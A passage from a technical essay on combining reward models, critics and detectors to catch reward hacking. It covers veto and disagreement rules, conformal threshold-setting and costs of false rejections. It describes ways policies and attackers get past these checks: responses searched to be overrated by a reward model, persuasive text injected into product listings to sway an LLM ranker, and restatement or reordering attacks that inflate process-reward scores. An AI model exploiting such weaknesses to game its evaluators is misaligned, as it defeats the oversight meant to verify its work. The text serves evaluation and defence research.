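| 1 | 0.24% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.1% |

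Five evaluators with a two-objection rule accept about as many bad outputs as three evaluators with a veto (3.1% against 2.7%), but they reject far fewer good ones (2.3% against 14.3%). However, this rule requires two more evaluators and can miss a flaw that only one of the five is able to recognise.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested such a rule, which they call a minority veto. They asked 14 language models to judge feedback that other models had written on 366 incorrect programs by school students. People labelled the feedback from six of those other models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote did no better, rejecting 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback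 and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

A pure veto would have caught more invalid items but rejected many more valid ones. The 14 judges unanimously approved only about 58% of the valid items, so a veto could have rejected up to 42% of them. The true figure is lower, because the 58% leaves out items on which some judges gave no usable answer. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid items that all 14 judges missed.

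Even when rejection required four objections, most of the rejected items were valid. Among 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, the rule would reject about 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four with the help of human labels, so it is not a general recommendation.

The study also shows that developers need to decide what a missing answer means. Nearly 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable at first. A rule that counts objections in effect treats these as approvals, and a rule that counts approvals does the reverse. Treating them as approvals worked better for Jain and colleagues because so few items were invalid. It would be riskier against an attacker, who could get an output through by making the evaluators' replies unreadable.

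### Checking the objection

Another fix keeps the veto but checks each objection before counting it. Suppose this check discards 80% of false objections and keeps 90% of justified ones. Each evaluator then wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs instead of 5%, but wrongly accepts 37% of bad ones instead of 30%. With five independent evaluators, the veto would reject 4.9% of good outputs instead of 22.6%, and accept 0.7% of bad ones instead of 0.24%.

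Shao and colleagues call this step meta-verification. Their verifier writes an analysis of a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for using the right format and for matching an expert's score:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|)

Under this formula, the verifier can report a nonexistent error in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward if its low score is right. So the researchers had experts grade the analyses themselves and trained a meta-verifier on those grades to check whether the errors in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality figures came from the meta-verifier, so they partly measure how well the verifier had learned to produce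 analyses that it grades highly.

For labelling new proofs, the same team combined the check on objections with a minority rule:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives m opinions. The analysis stands if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
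4. If no reported problem stands, the proof receives a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no error rate.

The calibrator in Barkallah and colleagues' method does a similar job. Without the calibrator, when they accepted every objection to a module as true, the method did worse on competition proofs than direct reading. The test does not isolate the effect of discarding false objections, because the calibrator also regrades every step and can report errors that the module checks missed.

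### Evaluators that reject everything

The calculations so far assume that every good output faces the same small risk of a false objection. In practice, an evaluator may work well on most tasks and reject every output on a few.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in programs that language models wrote to check solutions. These programs are not learned evaluators, but they can wrongly reject valid solutions, which matters for any veto. Each of 19 models wrote one checking program for each of 222 tasks, such as fixing software or changing a customer's booking. The researchers ran the programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones.

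Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In detailed records for nine of the models, such programs accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections. About a third of the programs in a separate batch by GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model in the main comparison, also rejected every solution.

In one task, a customer wanted to close a credit card. The checking program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions, each of which included that look-up. The model's own test had not included it, and that test never returned a pass anyway because the model had used up its budget for running code.

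A program can block every attack by rejecting everything. On tasks that involved changing data in a simulated environment, the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

In a veto ensemble, a single evaluator like this blocks every output for the task, even if the other evaluators are good. Requiring two objections would tolerate one such evaluator, but finding it first, by running each evaluator separately on several correct solutions, is safer. Yin and colleagues recommend including solutions that take different permitted routes, because a model tends to test its program only on the kind of solution it wrote the program for. They did not measure how much such tests would help.

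### Flagging disagreement instead

A disagreement flag ignores whether the scores are low and looks only at how far apart they are. With two evaluators and a limit d, it flags an output when |s₁ − s₂| > d. Here is how the two rules handle a reward model and a critic, if "high" means above t and a high and a low score differ by more than d:

| Reward model | Critic | Veto | Disagreement flag |
|---|---|---|---|
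| High | High | Pass | Pass |
| High | Low | Flag | Flag |
| Low | High | Flag | Flag |
| Low | Low | Flag | Pass |

The rules differ in the last row, where both scores are low. The output is probably bad, but nothing suggests that either evaluator overrates it, so only a developer who wants to remove bad outputs should flag it.

Both rules flag the third row, which is a problem if the aim is to catch outputs that exploit the reward model, because an output that the model scores low is probably not exploiting it. A one-sided rule, which flags an output only when the reward model's score exceeds the critic's by more than d, passes the third row and still flags the second.

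The two rules can also give different results when scores are near the threshold. With a veto threshold of t = 0.5 and a disagreement threshold of d = 0.3, an output with scores of 0.95 and 0.55 passes the veto but counts as disagreement. An output with scores of 0.48 and 0.45 fails the veto even though the evaluators nearly agree.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement to search for overrated responses. They trained a policy to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. If R₁ is the target's score, R₂ the second model's score and T the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the policy's reward was

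R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C ensures that a response the target scores poorly always gets a lower reward than one it scores highly. The weight λ is greater than 1, so a low R₂ matters more than a high R₁. The researchers kept responses with R₁ above T and a weighted gap, R₁ − λR₂, more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.

The search worked on three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if human judges preferred another response to the same prompt that the target model had scored lower. The success rates were 100% against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 50 examples per method. One language model judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the Llama model, though the attacks may have worked on the judge too. The flaws were often crude.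 The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to text without punctuation.

A more controlled experiment tested when disagreement is informative. As in Coste and colleagues' work, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for the truth. Among ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost no help in predicting quality. Among responses from the search, the correlation was −0.70, meaning that responses with more disagreement tended to be worse. This favours flagging only unusually large disagreements, because penalising every disagreement, as the penalised mean does, would mostly add noise for ordinary outputs.

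However, disagreement alone was not enough. Under a strict test, which required the gold score to be among the lowest for ordinary responses, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of the training prompts, but on only 16.4% when the two reward models were weighted equally. This is probably because an equally weighted search also finds responses that both models score highly but one scores higher than the other. Most of the success therefore depended on the second model's score being low, which is also what triggers a veto.

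These success rates don't measure how many attacks a disagreement flag would catch in use, because the search targeted responses on which the two models disagreed. An attacker or a policy in training may produce responses that don't cause such disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

The responses were still useful for repairing the target. The researchers added about 1,000 of them to its training data as examples of bad responses, retrained it, and then repeated the search and retraining once. After that, the search no longer succeeded, and a policy trained on the repaired model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

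## Setting a threshold on honest outputs

Vetoes and disagreement flags each need a threshold, such as t = 0.5 or d = 0.3, and a careless choice can flag a large share of honest outputs or almost nothing. Developers usually have many honest outputs but few attacks, or only old ones, so they can choose the threshold by the share of honest outputs it flags and measure afterwards how many attacks it catches.

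### From scores to a threshold

Each output first needs a suspicion score, where higher means more suspect. For a disagreement flag this can be the gap between the two evaluators. For the conservative minimum it is the minimum with its sign reversed, because a low minimum is the suspicious kind. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Collect n honest outputs that played no part in training or tuning the evaluators. These form the calibration set.
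2. Compute their suspicion scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the highest FPR that the application can tolerate.
4. Use the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, and flag new outputs that score above it.
5. Freeze the threshold. Then measure the FPR on new honest outputs and the TPR on attacks that influenced none of the earlier choices.

Statisticians call this the split-conformal method. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) gives the rule in step 4. With 1,000 honest outputs and a limit of 5%, the position is 0.95 × 1,001 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. Equivalently, the rule flags an output if its conservative minimum is below the 50th lowest in the calibration set.

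The extra 1 in the formula counts the new output. If that output is honest and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The rule flags it if it ranks in the top 50, so the probability of a false flag is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This probability does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the evaluators.

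Ties can make the target FPR unreachable when an evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. Suppose a critic answers only 0 or 1 and wrongly rejects 10% of honest outputs. About 100 of the 1,000 calibration outputs then have a minimum of 0, so the 50th lowest minimum is also 0. No minimum can be below 0, so the rule flags nothing. Flagging the zeros as well would give an FPR of 10%, so no threshold gives 5%. Bashari and colleagues mention adding a little random noise to break ties. Here that would bring the FPR to 5%, but only by randomly ignoring about half of the critic's rejections, including correct ones.

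### How far to trust the 5%

The guarantee covers the average FPR on honest outputs that are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and new outputs is equally likely. It does not cover how many attacked outputs the threshold catches. A threshold set for a 5% FPR catches 5% of attacked outputs if their suspicion scores have the same distribution as those of honest outputs, and fewer if the attack makes outputs look less suspicious. Shihab and colleagues calibrated one conformal defence on 1,000 honest solutions, and it detected almost nothing because the attacks moved scores within the honest range.

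Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, whereas the developer has only one. With 1,000 outputs, the true FPR of the frozen threshold is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of possible calibration sets, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of them. Bates and colleagues construct stricter thresholds that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these reduce detection somewhat. A binomial calculation is enough for a single limit. To be 95% sure of staying under 5%, a developer can use the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st, which lowers the average FPR to 3.9%.

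Measuring the FPR on new honest outputs adds a second sampling error. If the detector flags 50 of 1,000 outputs, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 7,300 outputs. When the calibration set and the test set both have 1,000 outputs, the two errors combine, and a detector correctly calibrated to 5% will usually have a measured FPR between 3% and 7%.

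These intervals assume independent outputs. Ten solutions to each of 100 problems carry less information than one solution to each of 1,000 problems, because a problem that causes scoring errors may cause them for all ten solutions.

Very low limits need far more data. With 1,000 calibration outputs and a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives position 1,000, so the threshold is the highest score. One odd output or labelling mistake can then move it a long way. Such a threshold is also hard to test, because a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% has a 37% chance of flagging none of 1,000 honest outputs, and flagging none is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

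Test results that rely on the same calibration set also share its errors. This matters when a developer wants to know whether a batch contains any attacks. Bates and colleagues show that the shared errors can make Fisher's method, a standard way to pool evidence from many tests, raise too many false alarms. With large sets and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, it flags 20.5% of clean batches instead of the intended 5%.

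### Two flags, one limit

As with any veto, false flags accumulate across evaluators. If two evaluators each have a threshold set to flag 5% of honest outputs, their combined false positive rate is 9.75% if their flags are independent, 10% if their flags never overlap, and 5% only if they always flag the same honest outputs.

With two evaluators, limiting each to a 2.5% false positive rate (FPR) keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, but this is stricter than necessary when both flag some of the same honest outputs. Calibrating the final decision avoids this problem. The conservative minimum makes this easy because it gives each output a single score, so one threshold can be set to the intended FPR regardless of the number of evaluators.

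### Attacks in the calibration set

The procedure assumes that every calibration output is honest. A developer who collects outputs from a policy already trained on the evaluator's score may include some exploits without noticing.

Attacks hidden in the calibration set raise the threshold if they look suspicious. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 calibration outputs are attacks with the highest suspicion scores. Only 29 of the 49 outputs above the threshold are then honest, so the FPR on new honest outputs falls to about 3%. The detector also misses attacks it would have caught with a clean calibration set. Bashari and colleagues found this pattern on nine datasets. Hidden attacks that look *less* suspicious than honest outputs can instead lower the threshold and raise the FPR.

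Deleting the most suspicious calibration outputs removes honest outputs with high scores along with outliers. If a developer deletes the top 20 and all of them were honest, the FPR rises to about 7%. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the most suspicious outputs, for example 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This recovered much of the lost detection.

### When honest outputs change

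A frozen threshold becomes less reliable as the outputs that the detector examines grow less like the calibration set. Training the policy changes those outputs even when the policy learns nothing dishonest, because its solutions may become longer or shorter, or use new methods. Suppose the suspicion scores of honest outputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives an FPR of 5%. If training raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 12.6%, and if it raises the average by a full standard deviation, the FPR rises to 26%.

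Recalibrating on the current policy's outputs corrects for such changes, but once the policy trains on the evaluator's score, some of those outputs may be exploits. If the developer keeps resetting the threshold to flag 5% of recent outputs, it will gradually shift to accept a spreading exploit. The new calibration outputs therefore need an independent check, such as having a person read the most suspicious ones.

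Best-of-n selection also breaks the match between the calibration outputs and the outputs being checked, because the selected output is not typical. Suppose a detector flags unusually high reward-model scores and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on ordinary outputs. The highest of 32 independent scores from the same distribution exceeds the threshold 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³²). If the developer instead selects the output with the highest minimum score across the ensemble and flags low minimums, the flag almost never applies to the winner. To get a meaningful FPR, the developer should run the same best-of-n selection on the calibration problems and set the threshold using the winners' scores.

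A detector can also have an acceptable overall FPR while flagging one group of honest outputs much more often than the rest. If 90% of honest solutions use a routine method and the detector flags 3% of these, it can flag 23% of the unusual solutions and still have an overall FPR of 5%. Separate thresholds for each group would fix this, but each threshold would be set on a smaller part of the calibration set and so have a larger sampling error. The developer would also need to know in advance which groups matter.

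### Thresholds in practice

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to product rankings and shows that a controlled false positive rate (FPR) reveals little about detection. It considers sellers who add persuasive text to a listing so that a language model will rank their product first. A language model judge scores each text for five persuasion techniques, such as disparaging rivals. Two smaller detectors look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance, and the system flags a text if any of the three exceeds its threshold.

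The researchers chose all three thresholds together on 288 attacks and 1,437 clean texts, aiming to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1%. They then tested these thresholds, unchanged, on 1,152 other attacks and 5,754 other clean texts. The false positive rate on the test set was 1.2%. Its 95% interval, 0.9% to 1.6%, accounts for the similarity between texts that answer the same query.

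This differs from the split-conformal method because known attacks helped to choose the thresholds. It carries no guarantee, and the 1% limit rested on only 14 of the clean texts, but the FPR held up well. The TPR depended heavily on the data:

| | Amazon listings | Web passages (MS MARCO) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, invented reasoning | 97.5% | 50.0% |
| TPR, invented reviews | 100% | 77.1% |
| FPR | 1.4% | 0.4% |

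Persuasive text about an informational page reads less like a sales pitch, so the judge gave it lower scores. Attacks still ranked well above honest texts, with an AUROC of at least 0.962 in every category. But Yu and colleagues had chosen the threshold mostly on shopping data, and it was too high for many of the web attacks. The web sample was small, with 96 attacks of each type, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

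A small change in the threshold could also have a large effect because the judge scores in steps of 0.1. With the scores for the five techniques combined, any threshold between 0.54 and 0.59 caught the same attacks, 89.6% of one type and 96.2% of the other. A threshold of 0.60 caught only 46% and 42%.

A threshold can fail to transfer even when the signal is good, as happened with one of the smaller detectors. It measures a text's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. On a separate collection of 1,776 attacks made of optimised strings, the frozen threshold of 20,000 caught 22%, with an FPR of 0.23%. A threshold of about 8,757 would have given an FPR of 1% on that collection and caught 23% to 63% of the attacks, depending on the model behind them.

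In the main test, a simple length limit caught 87.2% and 80.2% of the two types of attack with an FPR of 1.1%, because the attacked texts were typically more than three times as long as honest ones. When the researchers shortened the attacks to an honest length, the length limit did no better than chance, while the judge kept an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96. The shortened attacks were also much less effective. But a developer could not have learned from an honest calibration set that the length limit was so much easier to evade than the judge.

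Yu and colleagues departed from their protocol once, when they dropped a fourth component after a comparison on the test set. Validation data also favoured dropping it, and they report both versions. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini both generated the attacks and served as the judge, which may have made the attacks easier to detect. The attacker also did not know about the defence.

### How many flags are real

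Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of outputs that are attacked. Among all outputs, the detector correctly flags a share TPR · p and wrongly flags a share FPR · (1 − p), so

share of flags that are real attacks = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

The table applies this to the weak detector from the first section's invented example and to the overall rates of SCI-Defense:

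| Outputs attacked (p) | TPR 30%, FPR 10% | TPR 92.9%, FPR 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1% | 3% | 44% |
| 10% | 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |

In the SCI-Defense test, one text in six was an attack, and about 94% of the flags were correct. At the same error rates, more than half of the flags would be wrong on a site where one listing in a hundred is an attack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large catalogue would still produce many false flags, and their system records the reason for each flag so that the seller can contest it.

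The share of outputs that are exploits, p, changes during training. At the start it is close to zero, so nearly every flag is false. If the policy then learns an exploit that the detector can detect, p may rise quickly, and most flags will be correct. A sudden increase in the rate of flags may therefore be more informative than any single flag, though a change in the policy's honest outputs can also cause one.

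### What to do with a flagged output

In best-of-n, dropping a flagged output costs little as long as good alternatives remain, because the developer can take the next best. In training, the choice between dropping and penalising matters more. Suppose a GRPO group contains two correct solutions, with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, with a reward of 0, and the detector wrongly flags one of the correct solutions. GRPO then gives the four solutions these ratings:

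| | Correct | Correct, wrongly flagged | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Drop the flagged solution | +1.41 | none | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Set its reward to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the detector flags a correct solution, dropping it wastes it, and penalising it trains the policy away from it as strongly as from the wrong ones. But if the flagged solution is a real exploit, a penalty discourages it, while dropping it only withholds the reward. With either response, exploits that the detector misses still earn the full reward, so continued training will favour them.

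A developer can avoid most of these problems by sending flagged outputs to a slower but more reliable check. With SCI-Defense's rates and 1% of outputs attacked, this check would run on about 2% of all outputs. It can clear false flags, but it won't catch attacks that the detector missed.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues work out when a second check is worth its price. They suppose that the cheap evaluator's score w is the probability that the output is correct. Accepting it is then wrong with probability 1 − w, and rejecting it is wrong with probability w. If a wrong acceptance costs as much as five strong checks and a wrong rejection as much as four, the options have these expected costs, measured in strong checks:

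- accept: 5(1 − w)
- reject: 4w
- run the strong check: 1

Accepting gives the lowest loss when w is above 0.8, rejecting does when w is below 0.25, and outputs with scores in between go to the strong check. A two-threshold rule is optimal here for any pair of losses, although the middle range disappears if the losses from mistakes are small enough.

Real scores are rarely such accurate probabilities, so the researchers also designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as it runs. When the strong check rejects an output, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the output had scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if the output had scored below it. The two step sizes are set so that the share of bad outputs scoring above the threshold settles at the chosen limit. The algorithm also randomly sends a few confidently accepted and rejected outputs to the strong check,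 because its mistakes on such outputs would otherwise go undetected.

Unlike a frozen threshold, this method does not need exchangeable outputs. Its error limits hold, with some slack that shrinks over time, even if the outputs change in response to earlier decisions. But it needs a strong check that the developer can treat as the truth. It also controls only the average error, so its error rate can still be higher for one group of outputs than for others.

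In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. Running the strong check on every step solved 44.2% of puzzles, with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both error limits at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. The weaker evaluator alone solved 33.6%. The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, because the weaker evaluator's scores were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on these with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks.

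### What false rejections cost in training

Several experiments show what happens when training withholds rewards from correct answers. (They usually call a wrongly rejected answer a false negative. For a detector that treats a flag as a positive, the same mistake is a false positive.)

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a rule-based program that compares a model's final answer with the answer key. Of 226,000 answers the program rejected, 38.5% were correct according to two language models, both of which had to agree. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. Differences in wording, formatting and notation caused most of the false rejections. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not comparable with a 5% FPR, which is a share of all honest outputs.

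The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO, drawing eight answers per problem. Early in training, the program judged all eight answers wrong on 50% of the problems, but the language models did so on only 35%. On the 15% where they disagreed, the program gave every answer a reward of 0, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, although at least one answer deserved a reward.

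To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the rejected ones. This added 6% to the cost of training. For the general Qwen model, the results were:

| Test set | Rule-based program alone | With rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.65% | 32.40% |

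The ten-point gain is on 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check, and the training problems were ones on which the program had rejected correct answers. On other problems, scores rose or fell by about a point. The second model, which specialises in mathematics, gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a similar appeals process, and also uses the overturned rejections to estimate how often the program is wrong and to correct the training updates.

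A weakness of rechecking only the rejections, as a defence against reward hacking, is that the second evaluator can restore a reward but never remove one. Any answer that fools the second evaluator therefore gets through. With a conservative minimum, the second evaluator can only lower a score.

Random errors seem to do less harm, as in Hou's experiment with reversed verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. When each group of answers had a 20% chance of having all its results reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of normal training, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group's results flips the sign of every GRPO rating in it, so on average 80% − 20% = 60% of the correct signal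 remains.

Errors may do more damage when they affect individual answers rather than whole groups. With 10% of answers reversed separately, the best score in training averaged 0.864 over two runs, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.900 without errors. Results with language model judges were mixed. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's own scores kept rising. The smaller judge passed more than 90% of correct results but also too many incorrect ones. These were single runs, and Plesner and colleagues stress that they cannot establish whether false acceptances or false rejections are worse.

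Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a condition for learning from rewards with random errors. Let J be the share of correct outputs that receive a reward minus the share of incorrect outputs that do. In their model of GRPO, accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if it is negative. A smaller positive J slows learning but does not change the final accuracy. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, accuracy also switched from falling to rising at J = 0.

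False flags on a random 5% of outputs do little harm by this measure. If a checker rewards 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, J is 0.80, and withholding the reward from a random 5% of all outputs lowers it only to 0.76. But most of a real detector's false flags may fall on one valid method. If it flags every solution that uses this method, correct solutions that use it are never rewarded, while 10% of ordinary wrong ones still are. Training would then discourage the valid method more than it discourages mistakes, even with an overall FPR of 5%.

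## Attacks that change a solution's structure but not its correctness

To test a detector, Shihab and colleagues used structural attacks, which change the length, order or phrasing of a solution's steps without affecting its correctness. An ideal evaluator would give the solution the same score before and after the attack.

### Three ways to rewrite a solution

The researchers illustrate the attacks on the short sum from the first section:

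| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Original | a = 2 · 3 = 6; b = 5 − 1 = 4; a + b = 10 |
| Restatements inserted | a = 2 · 3 = 6; *let me restate: a is now defined*; b = 5 − 1 = 4; *to summarise: both a and b are computed*; a + b = 10 |
| Steps reordered | b = 5 − 1 = 4; a = 2 · 3 = 6; a + b = 10 |
| Confident words added | *clearly*, a = 2 · 3 = 6; *by definition*, b = 5 − 1 = 4; *it is immediate that* a + b = 10 |

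The restatements come from a small set of templates, and the confident phrases come from a list of seven. Reordering moves only steps that do not depend on each other. For example, the steps that compute a and b can go in either order, but the step that adds them stays last. The attack either reverses the order where possible or moves the step with the highest PRM score to the front or the back.

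These attacks are simple. Only reordering responds to the evaluator, through its use of the PRM's scores, and none of the attacks searches for the version that scores best. A policy in training could find more damaging changes.

### The test solutions

Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems: 400 from GSM8K, 400 from MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and 200 from PRMBench (a benchmark for PRMs). For half of the solutions, the same model then put an error into a step near the middle and carried it through to a wrong final answer, keeping the original style. A manual review of 200 corrupted solutions found that 98% had kept the style and that the error had changed the answer in all the valid ones. The researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 solutions.

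Three graduate researchers then checked 500 attacked solutions without knowing the PRM scores or the type of attack. They counted an attack as invalid if it changed the answer or broke the reasoning, for example by using a variable before defining it. They found 3.6% of the restatement attacks invalid, 11.3% of the reorderings and 1.1% of the attacks with confident words.

Shihab and colleagues say they filtered out the invalid attacks, but they removed only 313 of the 5,000 solutions for all reasons combined. If 11.3% of all reorderings were invalid, there would have been about 565 invalid ones. About 250 therefore probably remained, roughly 5% of the final set. A PRM should score those lower, so part of the measured effect of reordering may be correct scoring.

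### Inflation and lost correlation

The study measures the damage in two ways. The score-inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% after the attack. The loss of correlation is how much the Pearson correlation between score and correctness (coded as 1 or 0) falls after the attack.

Four invented solutions show that either kind of damage can occur alone:

| | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Inflation rate | Correlation |
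|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 1.00 |
| Every score rises by a fifth | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 100% | 1.00 |
| One correct solution drops | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.58 |

In the second row, best-of-n would still make the same choices, but a fixed threshold would accept more solutions. In the third row, no score is inflated, but the evaluator has become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

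The inflation rate is hard to compare between models. A score of 0.10 needs to rise by just over 0.01 to count, while a score above 0.91 can never count, because the scale ends at 1. A PRM that scores most solutions very highly will therefore look robust. The rate also ignores decreases. Restatements inflated 22.4% of the scores from Math-Shepherd, one of the PRMs in the study, even though they lowered its average score by 0.027.

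### Results for five PRMs and a critic

Each cell for an attack gives the loss of correlation, followed by the inflation rate in brackets:

| Evaluator | Correlation before | Restatements | Reordering | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 (22.4%) | 0.152 (32.8%) | 0.011 (6.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 (47.6%) | 0.035 (21.5%) | 0.015 (13.9%) |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 (11.8%) | 0.115 (30.2%) | 0.020 (9.5%) |
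| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 (38.8%) | 0.049 (15.1%) | 0.010 (8.1%) |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 (1.9%) | −0.014 (1.4%) | 0.002 (2.8%) |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 (not given) | 0.014 (not given) | 0.006 (not given) |

Restatements did the most damage to the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs, and reordering did the most to Skywork. Shihab and colleagues group Math-Shepherd with Skywork, but its losses from the two attacks are within each other's margins of error. Math-Shepherd lost 40% of its original correlation under reordering, the largest proportional loss in the table.

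Confident words had little effect on correlation. They lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.011, about as much as the neutral filler text used as a control (0.012).

RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores were only weakly correlated with correctness to begin with. A correlation of 0.100 means that correctness accounts for about 1% of the variation in its scores, and an evaluator that scored at random would show no drop in correlation. The weak baseline does not explain the low inflation rates, which could mean that most of its scores were already close to 1 or that its scores hardly respond to the text.

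The critic lost much less correlation than the four PRMs with a useful baseline, but it was no better at judging solutions to begin with. A critic that answers only 0 or 1 could have a correlation of 0.34 by passing 67% of correct solutions and 33% of an equal number of wrong ones.

### How restatements raise an average

Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every PRM, and a short calculation shows what padding does to an average. Suppose that a solution has k steps, that an attacker inserts m restatements, and that the original steps keep their scores. Then

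new score = (k × original average + m × restatement average) / (k + m)

Subtracting the original average gives

change = m/(k + m) × (restatement average − original average)

Padding raises the score whenever the restatements score higher, on average, than the solution's own steps. For example, if four steps average 0.70 and two added restatements score 0.95 each, the score rises to (2.80 + 1.90)/6 = 0.78. This 12% rise counts as inflation, but the 7% rise from a single restatement does not. Adding more of these restatements cannot raise the average above 0.95.

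The factor m/(k + m) makes short solutions easier to inflate. Two restatements make up two fifths of the steps when added to a three-step solution, but only a sixth when added to a ten-step one. Consistent with this, the Qwen PRM's correlation fell by 0.108 on GSM8K, where solutions are short, compared with 0.089 overall, although the margins of error overlap.

Adding restatements also helps bad solutions more than good ones. In the first section's example, the correct solution had an average step score of 0.96 and the solution with the slip had 0.47. If two restatements scoring 0.90 each are added to both, the correct solution falls to 0.94 and the wrong one rises to 0.64, so the gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.30. A restatement such as "both a and b are computed" contains no number, so a PRM has nothing to mark as wrong even when b is wrong.

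PRMs may also rate steps as correct too often. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing PRMs do this consistently and links it to their training data. In PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are.

The calculation does not account for the fact that a restatement can change the score of every step after it, since a PRM's score for a step depends on all the preceding text. Math-Shepherd's average fell slightly, either because the restatements scored lower than the other steps or because they lowered the scores of later steps.

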